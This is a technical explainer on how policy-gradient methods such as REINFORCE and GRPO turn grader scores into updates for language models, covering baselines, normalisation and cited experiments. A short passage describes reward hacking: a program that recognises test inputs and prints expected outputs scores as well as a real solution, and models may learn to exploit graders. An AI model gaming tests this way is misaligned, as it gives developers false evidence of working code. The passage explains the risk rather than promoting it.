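# How policy-gradient algorithms turn grader scores into learning signal

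## What a grader's score does in a training step

Policy-gradient algorithms are reinforcement-learning methods that sample a model's behaviour, score it, and adjust the model's parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more probable. The "policy" is whatever chooses the actions. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, and each action is a token, the word or piece of a word that the model adds to its text at one step. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presented an early class of these algorithms, called REINFORCE, for neural networks with random units. Developers apply policy-gradient algorithms to language models after the main training on text, mostly to improve them at mathematics, programming and other work whose results a program or a second model can check.

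That checker is the grader, and the number it returns for one answer is the score. The algorithm converts the score into a multiplier that determines whether an update raises or lowers the probability of that answer, and how strongly. Most papers call the score a "reward", though that word misleadingly suggests that the model receives something it wants.

### The training loop

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the procedure to a few steps: draw prompts from a corpus, have the model generate responses, have an outside source label them good or bad, and fine-tune the model on the labeled responses. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a commercial version of the method, describes the same loop. The platform samples several responses per prompt, runs the customer's grader on each, applies a policy-gradient update,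 and repeats until the data run out or the customer stops the job.

A rollout is an answer sampled during training. When the algorithm compares several rollouts for the same prompt, they form a group of size G. The algorithm converts the grader's score for each rollout into an advantage, which it then uses as a multiplier in the update. After one or a few updates on the same batch, it discards the old rollouts and samples new ones from the updated model.

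The model generates its own training data, so the data change as the model does. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters on a mathematics model with 1.3 billion parameters. One run fine-tuned the model on correct answers sampled from the starting model, and another used correct answers sampled from the current model during training. The two runs did about equally well early on, but the run with fresh samples later pulled clearly ahead on both benchmarks. Because the answers change, a grader has to judge kinds of answers late in a run that nobody had seen when it was written.

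### What graders return

OpenAI's *Graders* describes a typical set of graders. A string check returns 1 if the answer equals or contains a reference text and 0 otherwise. A text-similarity grader measures how close the answer is to a reference. A Python grader runs the customer's code on the answer and returns the number it produces. Grading by test suite works the same way. A model grader prompts a second language model to judge the answer and give a number within a stated range. Grades normally run from 0 to 1, and the guide recommends partial credit over pass or fail in some cases.

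A combined grader uses a formula to turn several graders' scores into one. In OpenAI's example, the model has to output a name and an email address. A similarity grader scores the name, a string check scores the email, and the final score is the average of the two. An answer with a perfect name and a wrong email gets 0.5, as does an answer with the right email and a name that bears no resemblance to the reference. The update uses only the final score, so both answers enter it with the same value.

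Grading errors are also recorded as scores. If the Python code throws an exception or the model grader replies with something other than a number, the grade is 0. A crashed grader therefore has the same effect on training as a wrong answer. The platform reports grader errors as separate metrics, and anyone who sees scores fall should check those metrics before blaming the model.

OpenAI is withdrawing the product. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. The only model that the reinforcement service trains, o4-mini, is due to be withdrawn on October 23, 2026, and the evaluation platform that shares these graders is due to close on November 30. In April, Microsoft (2026) was still extending o4-mini training on its Foundry platform to more regions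 and adding three models to the choice of graders. The types of grader do not depend on either company, since any training code can call a string match, a test suite or a judge model.

### From a score to a gradient

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(y)$ for the score. The quantity to raise is the expected score, which sums over every possible answer:

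$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

The grader does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient touches only the probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many possible answers. A piece of school calculus gets round the difficulty. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, hence $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and substituting this gives

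$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers that the model samples. REINFORCE estimates it by drawing some rollouts, multiplying each one's log-probability gradient by its score, and taking the mean. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected score. REINFORCE never differentiates the grader, so a compiler or a human can serve as one.

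The identity is easy to check for a model with a single parameter $z$ that passes with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose $p = 1/8$. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$, or 7/8. A passing rollout scores 1, so it contributes 7/8, and a failing rollout scores 0, so it contributes nothing. The average contribution is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64, which equals $p(1-p)$, the derivative of the pass probability with respect to $z$.

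The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which a small change of parameters most increases the probability of the text $y$, and it does not depend on the grader. Supervised fine-tuning follows the same vector, with a human-written answer as $y$. Shao and colleagues use this to put several training methods in one table, where much of the difference between them is in the "gradient coefficient" that multiplies the vector. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1. In rejection sampling, where developers train the model only on its own correct answers, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Policy-gradient methods also allow other values, including negative ones, which lower the answer's probability. Davis and Recht remark that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning on the model's own outputs.

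It follows that the score is not a target. A target is something a model's output should match, with an error to measure the gap, and here no such comparison takes place. Nor does the score describe the goal. The test file, the rubric and the judge's prompt all stay outside the update. OpenAI's model grader even writes out reasoning steps next to its number, and only the number goes into training as the reward. (A developer can of course put the criteria into the task prompt. The model then reads them as it reads any prompt, and the score is still only a multiplier.)

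Two graders that give the same rollouts the same scores produce the same update, whatever their designers intended. Suppose one program solves a coding task and another recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. If both pass the tests, both get a 1, and the update makes both kinds of text more probable. The update also affects similar answers, because the model uses the same parameters for all its answers. Training generalises only through this sharing, and nothing in the calculation specifies that solving the task is the similarity that should matter.

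OpenAI advises customers to make tasks guess-proof, since a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning. To check whether a model has learned to exploit the grader, it compares the grader's scores with human experts' evaluations and looks for cases where the grader's are high and the experts' are low. Honest grading mistakes affect the reward just as easily. Shao and colleagues observe that the methods in their table all rely fully on the score, and they cite PRM800K, a set of carefully made human annotations of mathematical solutions, in which about 20% of the annotations are wrong.

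### The GRPO formula

Plain REINFORCE with scores between 0 and 1 never pushes any rollout down; it only pushes some up harder than others. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, some reference value for the prompt, so that worse-than-usual answers get a negative multiplier. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm from 2017 onwards, trains a second network to predict that value. The second network is typically about as large as the model, and it has to be accurate at every token although the grader usually scores only the finished answer. Shao and colleagues did away with it in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes the average score of the group as the baseline. For a group of rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, GRPO maximises the expected value of

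$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big]-\beta\, D_{i,t}\Big\}, \qquad \hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of rollout $o_i$ in tokens, $\hat{A}_i$ is its advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Between the grader and the gradient, a score meets the following operations:

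1. Compare. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from the score.
2. Divide. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt weighs in the batch.
3. Discard. If all the scores in a group are equal, every difference from the mean is zero and the scores teach nothing. Many training recipes drop such groups from the batch.
4. Spread over tokens. Every token of the rollout gets the same advantage, and the factor $1/L_i$ averages over the rollout's length.
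5. Clip. The $\min$ and $\operatorname{clip}$ terms stop a token's gradient once its probability has moved a set fraction in the rewarded direction.

The last term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, does not depend on the score. It is the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. GRPO estimates the distance as $D = u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is a token's probability under the reference model divided by its current probability. $D$ is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. In the gradient, the penalty adds $\beta(u-1)$ to the advantage. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04, so a token that has become half as probable as in the reference model gets an upward push of 0.04, and a token that has become more probable gets a downward push of less than 0.04. Advantages after the division are of the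 order of 1, so the penalty is weak. A token has to become 26 times less probable than in the reference model before the upward push equals an advantage of 1.

In the original experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 school and competition mathematics questions, with 64 rollouts per question scored by a trained reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH. They made only one update per batch of rollouts, so $\rho_{i,t}$ stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect. They also report that GRPO beat online rejection sampling on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and they credit its ability to vary the coefficient and to penalise bad answers. However, the grader changed along with the algorithm, which weakens the comparison. Their table lists a correctness rule for the rejection-sampling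 run and a learned reward model for the GRPO run.

Another of their measurements fits the derivation. Training made the majority-vote answer among K samples correct more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of the K samples was correct. The researchers conclude that training mostly made the model produce correct answers more often on problems it could already solve. A score can only multiply the gradient of a text the model has produced. OpenAI accordingly tells customers that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve through the service.

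*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used open-source training library, still lists the KL estimate as one of the method's main steps. But *Reasoning Curriculum* drops the KL penalty and keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. *AgentMath* (2025) also drops the penalty, and it adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores in a group are equal. "GRPO" can refer to any of these versions, so readers have to check the formula to know what a run rewarded.

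### Four prompts with eight rollouts each

Suppose a grader for programming tasks runs a test suite on each answer and returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A training batch holds four prompts, and the model produces eight rollouts for each.

| Prompt | Passes | Failures | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 0.875 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 0.125 |
| D | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The mean score of a group estimates the pass rate $p$, the probability that the current model's answer to that prompt passes. With eight rollouts, the estimate is rough. A prompt with a true pass rate of 1/8 gives no passes in about 34% of groups, so C and D may be equally hard for this model.

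If the update uses the raw scores, 12 of the 32 rollouts have a multiplier of 1 and the other 20 have a multiplier of 0. The one success on C then counts as much as each of the seven successes on A, and the failure on A has no effect. Subtracting the group's mean gives the failures on A, B and C negative advantages, so they also affect the update. It changes nothing on D, where all eight scores are 0 and so are the mean and the advantages, whether the programs missed a single edge case or did not compile.

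## Choosing what each score is compared with

Subtracting the group's mean changes the multiplier of every rollout on prompts A, B and C, but it doesn't change the average direction of the update. Subtracting almost any other number wouldn't change that direction either. Developers therefore choose a baseline mostly for how much noise it removes and how much compute it needs.

### The baseline argument

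Let $b$ be a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the answer $y$. Its contribution to the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. An equal push on every answer therefore cancels out on average.

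The model with one parameter and a pass rate of 1/8 illustrates the cancellation. Its log-probability gradient is 7/8 for a pass and −1/8 for a failure. With a baseline of $b = 1/8$, a pass contributes 7/8 × 7/8 = 49/64 and a failure contributes −1/8 × −1/8 = 1/64. The average is 1/8 × 49/64 + 7/8 × 1/64 = 7/64, the same as without a baseline. The baseline reduces the variance of a single rollout's contribution from 0.084 to 0.062.

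Subtracting the pass rate usually lowers the variance, but not always. If the same model has a pass rate of 7/8, subtracting it raises the variance from 0.002 to 0.062. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) derives the baseline with the lowest variance. It is an average of the scores, each weighted by the squared length of that answer's log-probability gradient. In the one-parameter model with a pass rate of 1/8, this baseline is 7/8 and the variance drops to zero. In this toy model, the rarer outcome always has the longer gradient. When passing and failing answers have gradients of similar length, the weighted average is close to the plain mean, so the mean is a reasonable default.

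### The available baselines

PPO's second network, the critic, bases its prediction on the text so far. *Le Critique* (2026) shows that such a baseline does not bias the gradient if, given the text so far, any further information it uses is independent of the token the model is about to choose. This condition rules out using later tokens or the answer's own score. If a critic meets it, bad predictions only add noise. But PPO's usual advantage formula also replaces part of the actual return with the critic's predictions, and errors there do bias the gradient. This is presumably why Huang and colleagues list PPO among the algorithms that break the independence assumption.

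*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that the group is the better comparison because all its rollouts answer the same prompt, a reason separate from any savings in compute. Comparing these rollouts cancels the prompt's difficulty, which a critic has to estimate and can get wrong. But the paper goes too far in claiming that the group involves no estimating. The group's mean is itself an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.18 for eight rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5.

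REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean score of the other $G-1$ rollouts. The model samples those rollouts independently of the one being scored, so subtracting their mean doesn't bias the gradient. ReMax subtracts the score of the answer the model gives when it always picks its most probable token. This doesn't bias the gradient either, but it requires generating one more answer per prompt.

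GRPO's mean includes the rollout's own score, which seems to violate the condition. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a short proof that this hardly matters. Let $m$ be the mean of all $G$ scores and $b_i$ the mean of all except $r_i$. The scores sum to $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, hence

$$m = \frac{r_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_i - m = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

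Subtracting the group's mean from each score gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. With eight rollouts the factor is 7/8, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets. The factor matters only if group sizes differ within a batch, because a group of two is scaled by 1/2 and a group of eight by 7/8. The proof covers only subtracting the mean, not dividing by the group's spread. The spread also includes the answer's own score, so *Cord* (2026) omits the division.

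REINFORCE++ averages across prompts. In the batch of four prompts, 12 of the 32 rollouts passed, so the batch mean is 0.375.

| Baseline | Success on A | Failure on A | Success on C | Failure on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of the other rollouts | 0.14 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group mean | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Batch mean | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.625 | −0.375 |

With the batch mean as the baseline, a success on the easy prompt A counts as much as a success on the hard prompt C. The expected gradient is still correct up to a constant factor, but differences in prompt difficulty add noise to the advantages. The failures on D now get nonzero advantages too, even though their scores are tied.

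Personalized GRPO (P-GRPO), from Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, keeps a running history of scores for each group of users with similar preferences. It subtracts the history's mean $\mu_h$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_h$. Wang and colleagues split the result into two parts:

$$\frac{r_i-\mu_h}{\sigma_h} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_h}\,\hat{A}_i + \frac{m-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}$$

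Here $\hat{A}_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage and $\sigma$ is the spread of scores in the current group. The last term is the same for all rollouts in the group and is positive when they score better than past scores for such users.

On MovieLens, a dataset of film choices, a model with 8 billion parameters had to pick a user's next film from four candidates. P-GRPO reached 65.77% accuracy and standard GRPO 63.79%. Training curves were also better with ten clusters of users than with a single cluster, which Wang and colleagues equate with REINFORCE++. By their definition, a GRPO group holds rollouts for one user and one prompt, so other users' scores never enter its mean. This conflicts with their explanation that P-GRPO does better because standard GRPO favours majority preferences. Replacing the group mean with $\mu_h$ cannot change the expected direction of the update either. The two-point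 gain must come from the different divisor, less noise, or chance.

### The same score can count for or against an answer

Suppose a judge model grades summaries from 0 to 1, and the training run samples four summaries per prompt. Early in the run, the summaries for one prompt score 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.4, so the summary that scored 0.6 has an advantage of +0.2. Later, after the model has improved, the summaries for the same prompt score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The mean is now 0.8, so the summary that scored 0.6 has an advantage of −0.2, even if its text is identical to the earlier one.

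Adding 0.3 to each of the early scores gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, but the advantages do not change. A lenient judge and a strict one therefore produce the same learning signal if their scores differ by a constant. Similarly, a bonus of 0.2 for valid JSON has no effect when every rollout in a group is valid JSON, but it counts against the occasional invalid rollout in other groups.

Comparing each score with the group's mean sets no minimum standard. In a group with scores of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, the best answer gets an advantage of +0.075, and the update makes it more probable even if 0.1 means "unusable" on the judge's rubric.

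To enforce a minimum standard, a developer has to build it into the grader, for instance by returning 0 for every answer below the minimum. Subtracting a fixed 0.5 instead of the group's mean would give all four answers negative advantages, but the probability they lose has to go to other answers. The fixed reference changes individual updates, most visibly in tied groups, but by the baseline argument it cancels out on average. The expected update therefore depends only on how an answer compares with the model's other answers to that prompt.

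Because each score is compared with the group's mean, one wrong score can distort the advantages of the whole group. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes this problem for learned reward models whose scores have no upper limit. If four answers deserve 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, but the reward model mistakenly gives the worst one 5, the mean rises to 1.625 and the three better answers all get negative advantages. RLOO, which leaves each answer's own score out of the mean, doesn't prevent this because it only multiplies these advantages by 4/3. A mistake does less damage when the grader's scores are limited to the range 0 to 1. If the worst answer gets 1 instead of 5, the best answer's advantage is −0.025.

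### Is the group mean biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, claim that centring on the group's mean systematically shortchanges hard prompts. For pass-or-fail scores, the argument runs as follows:

1. The true advantage of a rollout is its score minus the pass rate, $r - p$. GRPO has to use the group's mean $\hat{p}$ instead of $p$, so its error is $p - \hat{p}$ for every rollout in the group.
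2. Tied groups produce no update, so only untied groups matter for learning.
3. Among untied groups, the average of $\hat{p}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p} \mid \text{untied}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1-(1-p)^G-p^G}$$

which is above $p$ when $p < 1/2$ and below $p$ when $p > 1/2$.

4. The advantages that drive learning are therefore too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones, and the model learns too little from the hard prompts and too much from the easy ones.

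With a pass rate of 1/8 and eight rollouts per group, $\hat{p}$ averages 0.19 across the untied groups. If the pass rate is below $1/G$, $\hat{p}$ is higher than the pass rate in every untied group, because each one contains at least one success and $\hat{p}$ is then at least $1/G$.

The argument goes wrong in moving from the second step to the fourth. Tied groups add zero to the update, but the expected gradient is an average over all groups, so leaving out those zeros changes it. Yang and colleagues note in an appendix that the expected error is zero when tied groups are included. RLOO is unbiased over all groups, and group centring is RLOO times a constant.

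Restricting the average to untied groups affects successes and failures differently. On the prompt with a pass rate of 1/8, the true advantage of a success is 0.875, and its average advantage in untied groups is 0.766. The ratio is 7/8, which is the constant $(G-1)/G$. The restriction has almost no effect on successes because a group with one success on a hard prompt nearly always has a failure too. For a failure, the true advantage is −0.125 and the average in untied groups is −0.180. The restriction matters more here because it excludes every group in which a failure had an advantage of zero.

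The size of the update also contradicts the conclusion about hard prompts. In the one-parameter model, the true gradient is 0.109. The group-centred update averages 0.096 over all groups, which is 7/8 of the true gradient, and 0.146 over untied groups alone. Judged only by its untied groups, this hard prompt moves the model more than it should. That excess affects training if the recipe resamples the same prompt until its group is untied. If the recipe instead replaces tied groups with groups from other prompts, the hard prompt appears in fewer updates by the same factor, and the two effects cancel.

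Yang and colleagues also propose a remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), which compares a prompt's pass rate with a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy. It strengthens the advantages of successes on hard prompts and failures on easy ones, and weakens the others. Adding it to GRPO raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 25.7 to 27.1 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The gain on the harder MATH500 problems was 3.4 points. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of the running estimate, Qwen3-4B-Base still averaged 47.8.

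These gains are a reason to try weighting by difficulty, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. The theorem covers only centred scores, whereas the GRPO formula in the experiments also divides them by the group's spread, which separately changes the weight of hard prompts.

### When the score depends on the other rollouts

The argument for RLOO and group centring assumes that an answer does not affect the other rollouts' scores. This holds for many graders, including test suites and answer checkers, but not for a grader with a diversity bonus, which rewards each answer for differing from the rest of its group. With such a bonus, an unusual answer raises all the other scores and so affects its own baseline through them.

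Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out the consequence. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the score that answer $y$ can expect for itself, and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total that the other $G-1$ rollouts can expect when $y$ is in the group. The expected update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

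up to a positive factor. To raise the group's average score, $\alpha$ has to be +1. A baseline that does not depend on the group gives $\alpha = 0$, so the update ignores the effect on the others. RLOO and group centring give $\alpha = -1/(G-1)$. They penalise an answer for raising the other scores, which is how the paper comes to call the procedure a tournament.

With two rollouts, group centring cancels the bonus. Suppose that both answers have a quality of 0.8 and that the grader multiplies quality by $1 + 2d$, where $d$ is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Both answers score 2.4 if they differ and 0.8 if they are the same, so the scores are tied and the advantages are zero in either case. For a simple bonus that depends on pairs of answers, group centring keeps 1/3 of the intended weight with four rollouts and 3/7 with eight, and the share is always less than half. A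 developer can compensate by multiplying the bonus by 3 with four rollouts or by 7/3 with eight, but no multiplier works with two. If the bonus multiplies an answer's quality, as in this example, no multiplier gives an exact correction.

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3.5-9B. In the simplest experiment, the model answered with one of four letters, worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. The theory has a closed-form prediction for 12 of the runs. In each of these, the absolute differences between the predicted and final probabilities of the four letters summed to within 0.018. With two rollouts, GRPO put all the probability on the best letter, even when the bonus was five times that letter's value.

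GlobalOpinionQA is a set of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. Researchers trained a model to answer as a random adult from a given country, using a score meant to make its answers match that country's distribution. On 510 unseen questions, the untrained model had a squared error of 0.197. GRPO with two rollouts raised the error to 0.491, and on 97% of the test items at least nine in ten of the model's answers were the same. With four or eight rollouts, the error was about 0.18, slightly better than no training. Plain REINFORCE, which omits the group baseline, reached 0.131, so the baseline made the results worse here.

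The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with $G$ times the change it makes to the group's average score. For three or more rollouts,

$$A_i = R(\text{group}) - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\text{group without } i)$$

where $R$ is the total score, computed each time as if the remaining answers were the whole group. The subtracted term does not depend on answer $i$, so the baseline argument holds again. A variant for two rollouts estimates that term from the other answer and the rest of the batch. Team-GRPO's error on the survey questions was between 0.074 and 0.081 at all three group sizes.

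The last experiment used NoveltyBench, which draws ten answers to each open-ended prompt, counts the distinct ones, and computes a "utility" from the quality of those that are new. The training score multiplied quality by a diversity term. These are the averages over three seeds:

| Model | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 | Quality of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
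| GRPO, 2 rollouts | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, 2 rollouts | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, 8 rollouts | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

GRPO did better when judged only on the quality of single answers, so a run with a diversity bonus also needs a separate count of distinct answers. With two rollouts, raising the bonus's weight from 0.25 to 2 made GRPO's answers more alike, because the bonus then only magnifies the difference in quality between two dissimilar answers. The evidence comes from one model and short runs of 150 to 500 steps, but the results match the predictions closely enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

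Some scores that depend on the group are safe to centre. When a judge ranks the rollouts against one another, its scores add up to a fixed total, and the developer wants each answer to beat the rest. Centring still rewards that, but it overstates the ranking's weight by a factor of $G/(G-1)$, or 8/7 with eight rollouts, which matters only if the ranking is one part of a larger score. Team-GRPO would be the wrong choice for such a judge, since no answer can change a fixed total. For bonuses based on pairwise distances, the correction reuses numbers that the grader has already computed. For a judge that scores the whole set at once, the correction requires $G$ more judge runs per group.

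## Dividing by the group's spread when scores are pass or fail

Subtracting the group's mean leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, provided the grader scores each answer on its own. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's spread. For a single prompt, this changes only the size of the expected update. But a batch adds up the updates from many prompts, so scaling them by different amounts changes how much each prompt counts and therefore the direction of the total.

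When scores are pass or fail, the number of passes in a group determines both the mean and the spread of its scores, so we can calculate the exact effect of dividing by the spread with simple algebra.

### The advantages of a pass and a failure

Suppose that $k$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group pass. The group's mean is $\hat p = k/G$. A passing rollout lies $1-\hat p$ above the mean and a failing one lies $\hat p$ below it, so the variance of the scores is

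$$\sigma^2 = \hat p\,(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat p)\,\hat p^2 = \hat p\,(1-\hat p)$$

Dividing each distance from the mean by $\sigma$ gives the two advantages:

$$\hat A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-\hat p}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}} \qquad\qquad \hat A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

These are the values for the running batch of four prompts:

| Prompt | Passes | Spread | Pass, mean-only | Failure, mean-only | Pass, divided | Failure, divided |
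|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 8 | 0.331 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| B | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| C | 1 of 8 | 0.331 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| D | 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation doubles the advantages on B and triples them on A and C. On D the formula gives 0/0, which training code turns into zero. Some code computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator, which lowers an advantage of 2.65 to 2.47. This shrinks the advantages in every group of eight by the same factor, so their relative sizes across prompts don't change.

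The largest advantages go to whichever result is rare in its group. A lone pass gets $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 in a group of 8 and 7.94 in a group of 64. Without division, its advantage is always below 1. A large advantage is useful if the lone pass is a real solution to a hard problem, but a wrongly accepted answer gets the same advantage. Suppose the model cannot solve a prompt, but the grader wrongly accepts 1 in 100 of its answers. About 8% of groups of eight then contain a false pass. Nearly all of these contain exactly one, and that rollout gets +2.65. If an answer checker instead rejects one of eight correct answers for its unusual notation, that answer gets −2.65. Grading errors do the most damage in lone passes and lone failures, so a sample of both is worth reading during a run.

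### The size of a prompt's update

Write $\bar s_+$ for the mean log-probability gradient of the passing rollouts in a group and $\bar s_-$ for that of the failing ones. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the averaging over an answer's length, the update for one prompt is the average of each rollout's advantage times its gradient. The passing rollouts make up a fraction $\hat p$ of the group and the failing ones a fraction $1-\hat p$, so

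$$g = \hat p\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}\;\bar s_+ \;-\; (1-\hat p)\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}\;\bar s_- \;=\; \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big) \;=\; \sigma\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big)$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds for a single group of any size and for any model. In mean-only GRPO, each advantage is $\sigma$ times as large, so the update is $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$.

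The vector in brackets points from the failing answers towards the passing ones. It is the same under the two rules, which differ only in the number that multiplies it. With division, that number is 0.33 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.33 for C. Without division, it is 0.11, 0.25 and 0.11. If the vector has the same length on every prompt, B supplies 43% of the batch's total push with division and 53% without, while A and C each supply 28% with division and 23% without.

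Under both rules, the passing rollouts get as much total weight as the failing ones. On C, only one rollout passes, so its gradient counts as much as those of the seven failures combined. Any quirk of that rollout, such as an odd phrase or a lucky guess, therefore gets all of the passing weight in the update.

The weight $\sigma$ remains when the objective is clipped. In *When Right Meets Wrong*, Li, Lan and Qi (2026) write the clipped GRPO objective as $\sigma$ times the difference between the average clipped probability ratio for passing answers and the average for failing answers.

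### What each rule maximises

The identity describes one group. Averaging over many groups shows what quantity training raises.

Let $p$ be the true pass rate. By the logarithm identity behind REINFORCE, the average log-probability gradient of a passing answer is $\nabla p/p$. Since the gradients of all answers average to zero, the average for a failing answer is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. The difference between them is

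$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

In a large group, $\hat p$ is close to $p$, so $\sigma^2$ is close to $p(1-p)$. Each rule then follows the gradient of a different function of the pass rate:

- Mean-only GRPO multiplies the difference by $p(1-p)$ and gets $\nabla p$. It raises the pass rate itself.
- GRPO multiplies it by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and gets $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$.
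- Training on passing samples only, with an average over the passes, gives $\nabla p/p$, the gradient of $\log p$.

Davis and Recht derive all three as cases of one formula. The table shows how much each objective gains when the pass rate on one prompt rises by five percentage points.

| Pass rate rises | Gain in $p$ | Gain in $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | Gain in $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 5% to 10% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
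| from 50% to 55% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| from 90% to 95% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

With mean-only GRPO, a five-point gain in pass rate counts the same anywhere, but with division it counts about twice as much at either end of the range as in the middle. Division is therefore a poor way to favour hard prompts in particular, because it favours nearly solved prompts just as much, whereas the logarithm favours only hard ones.

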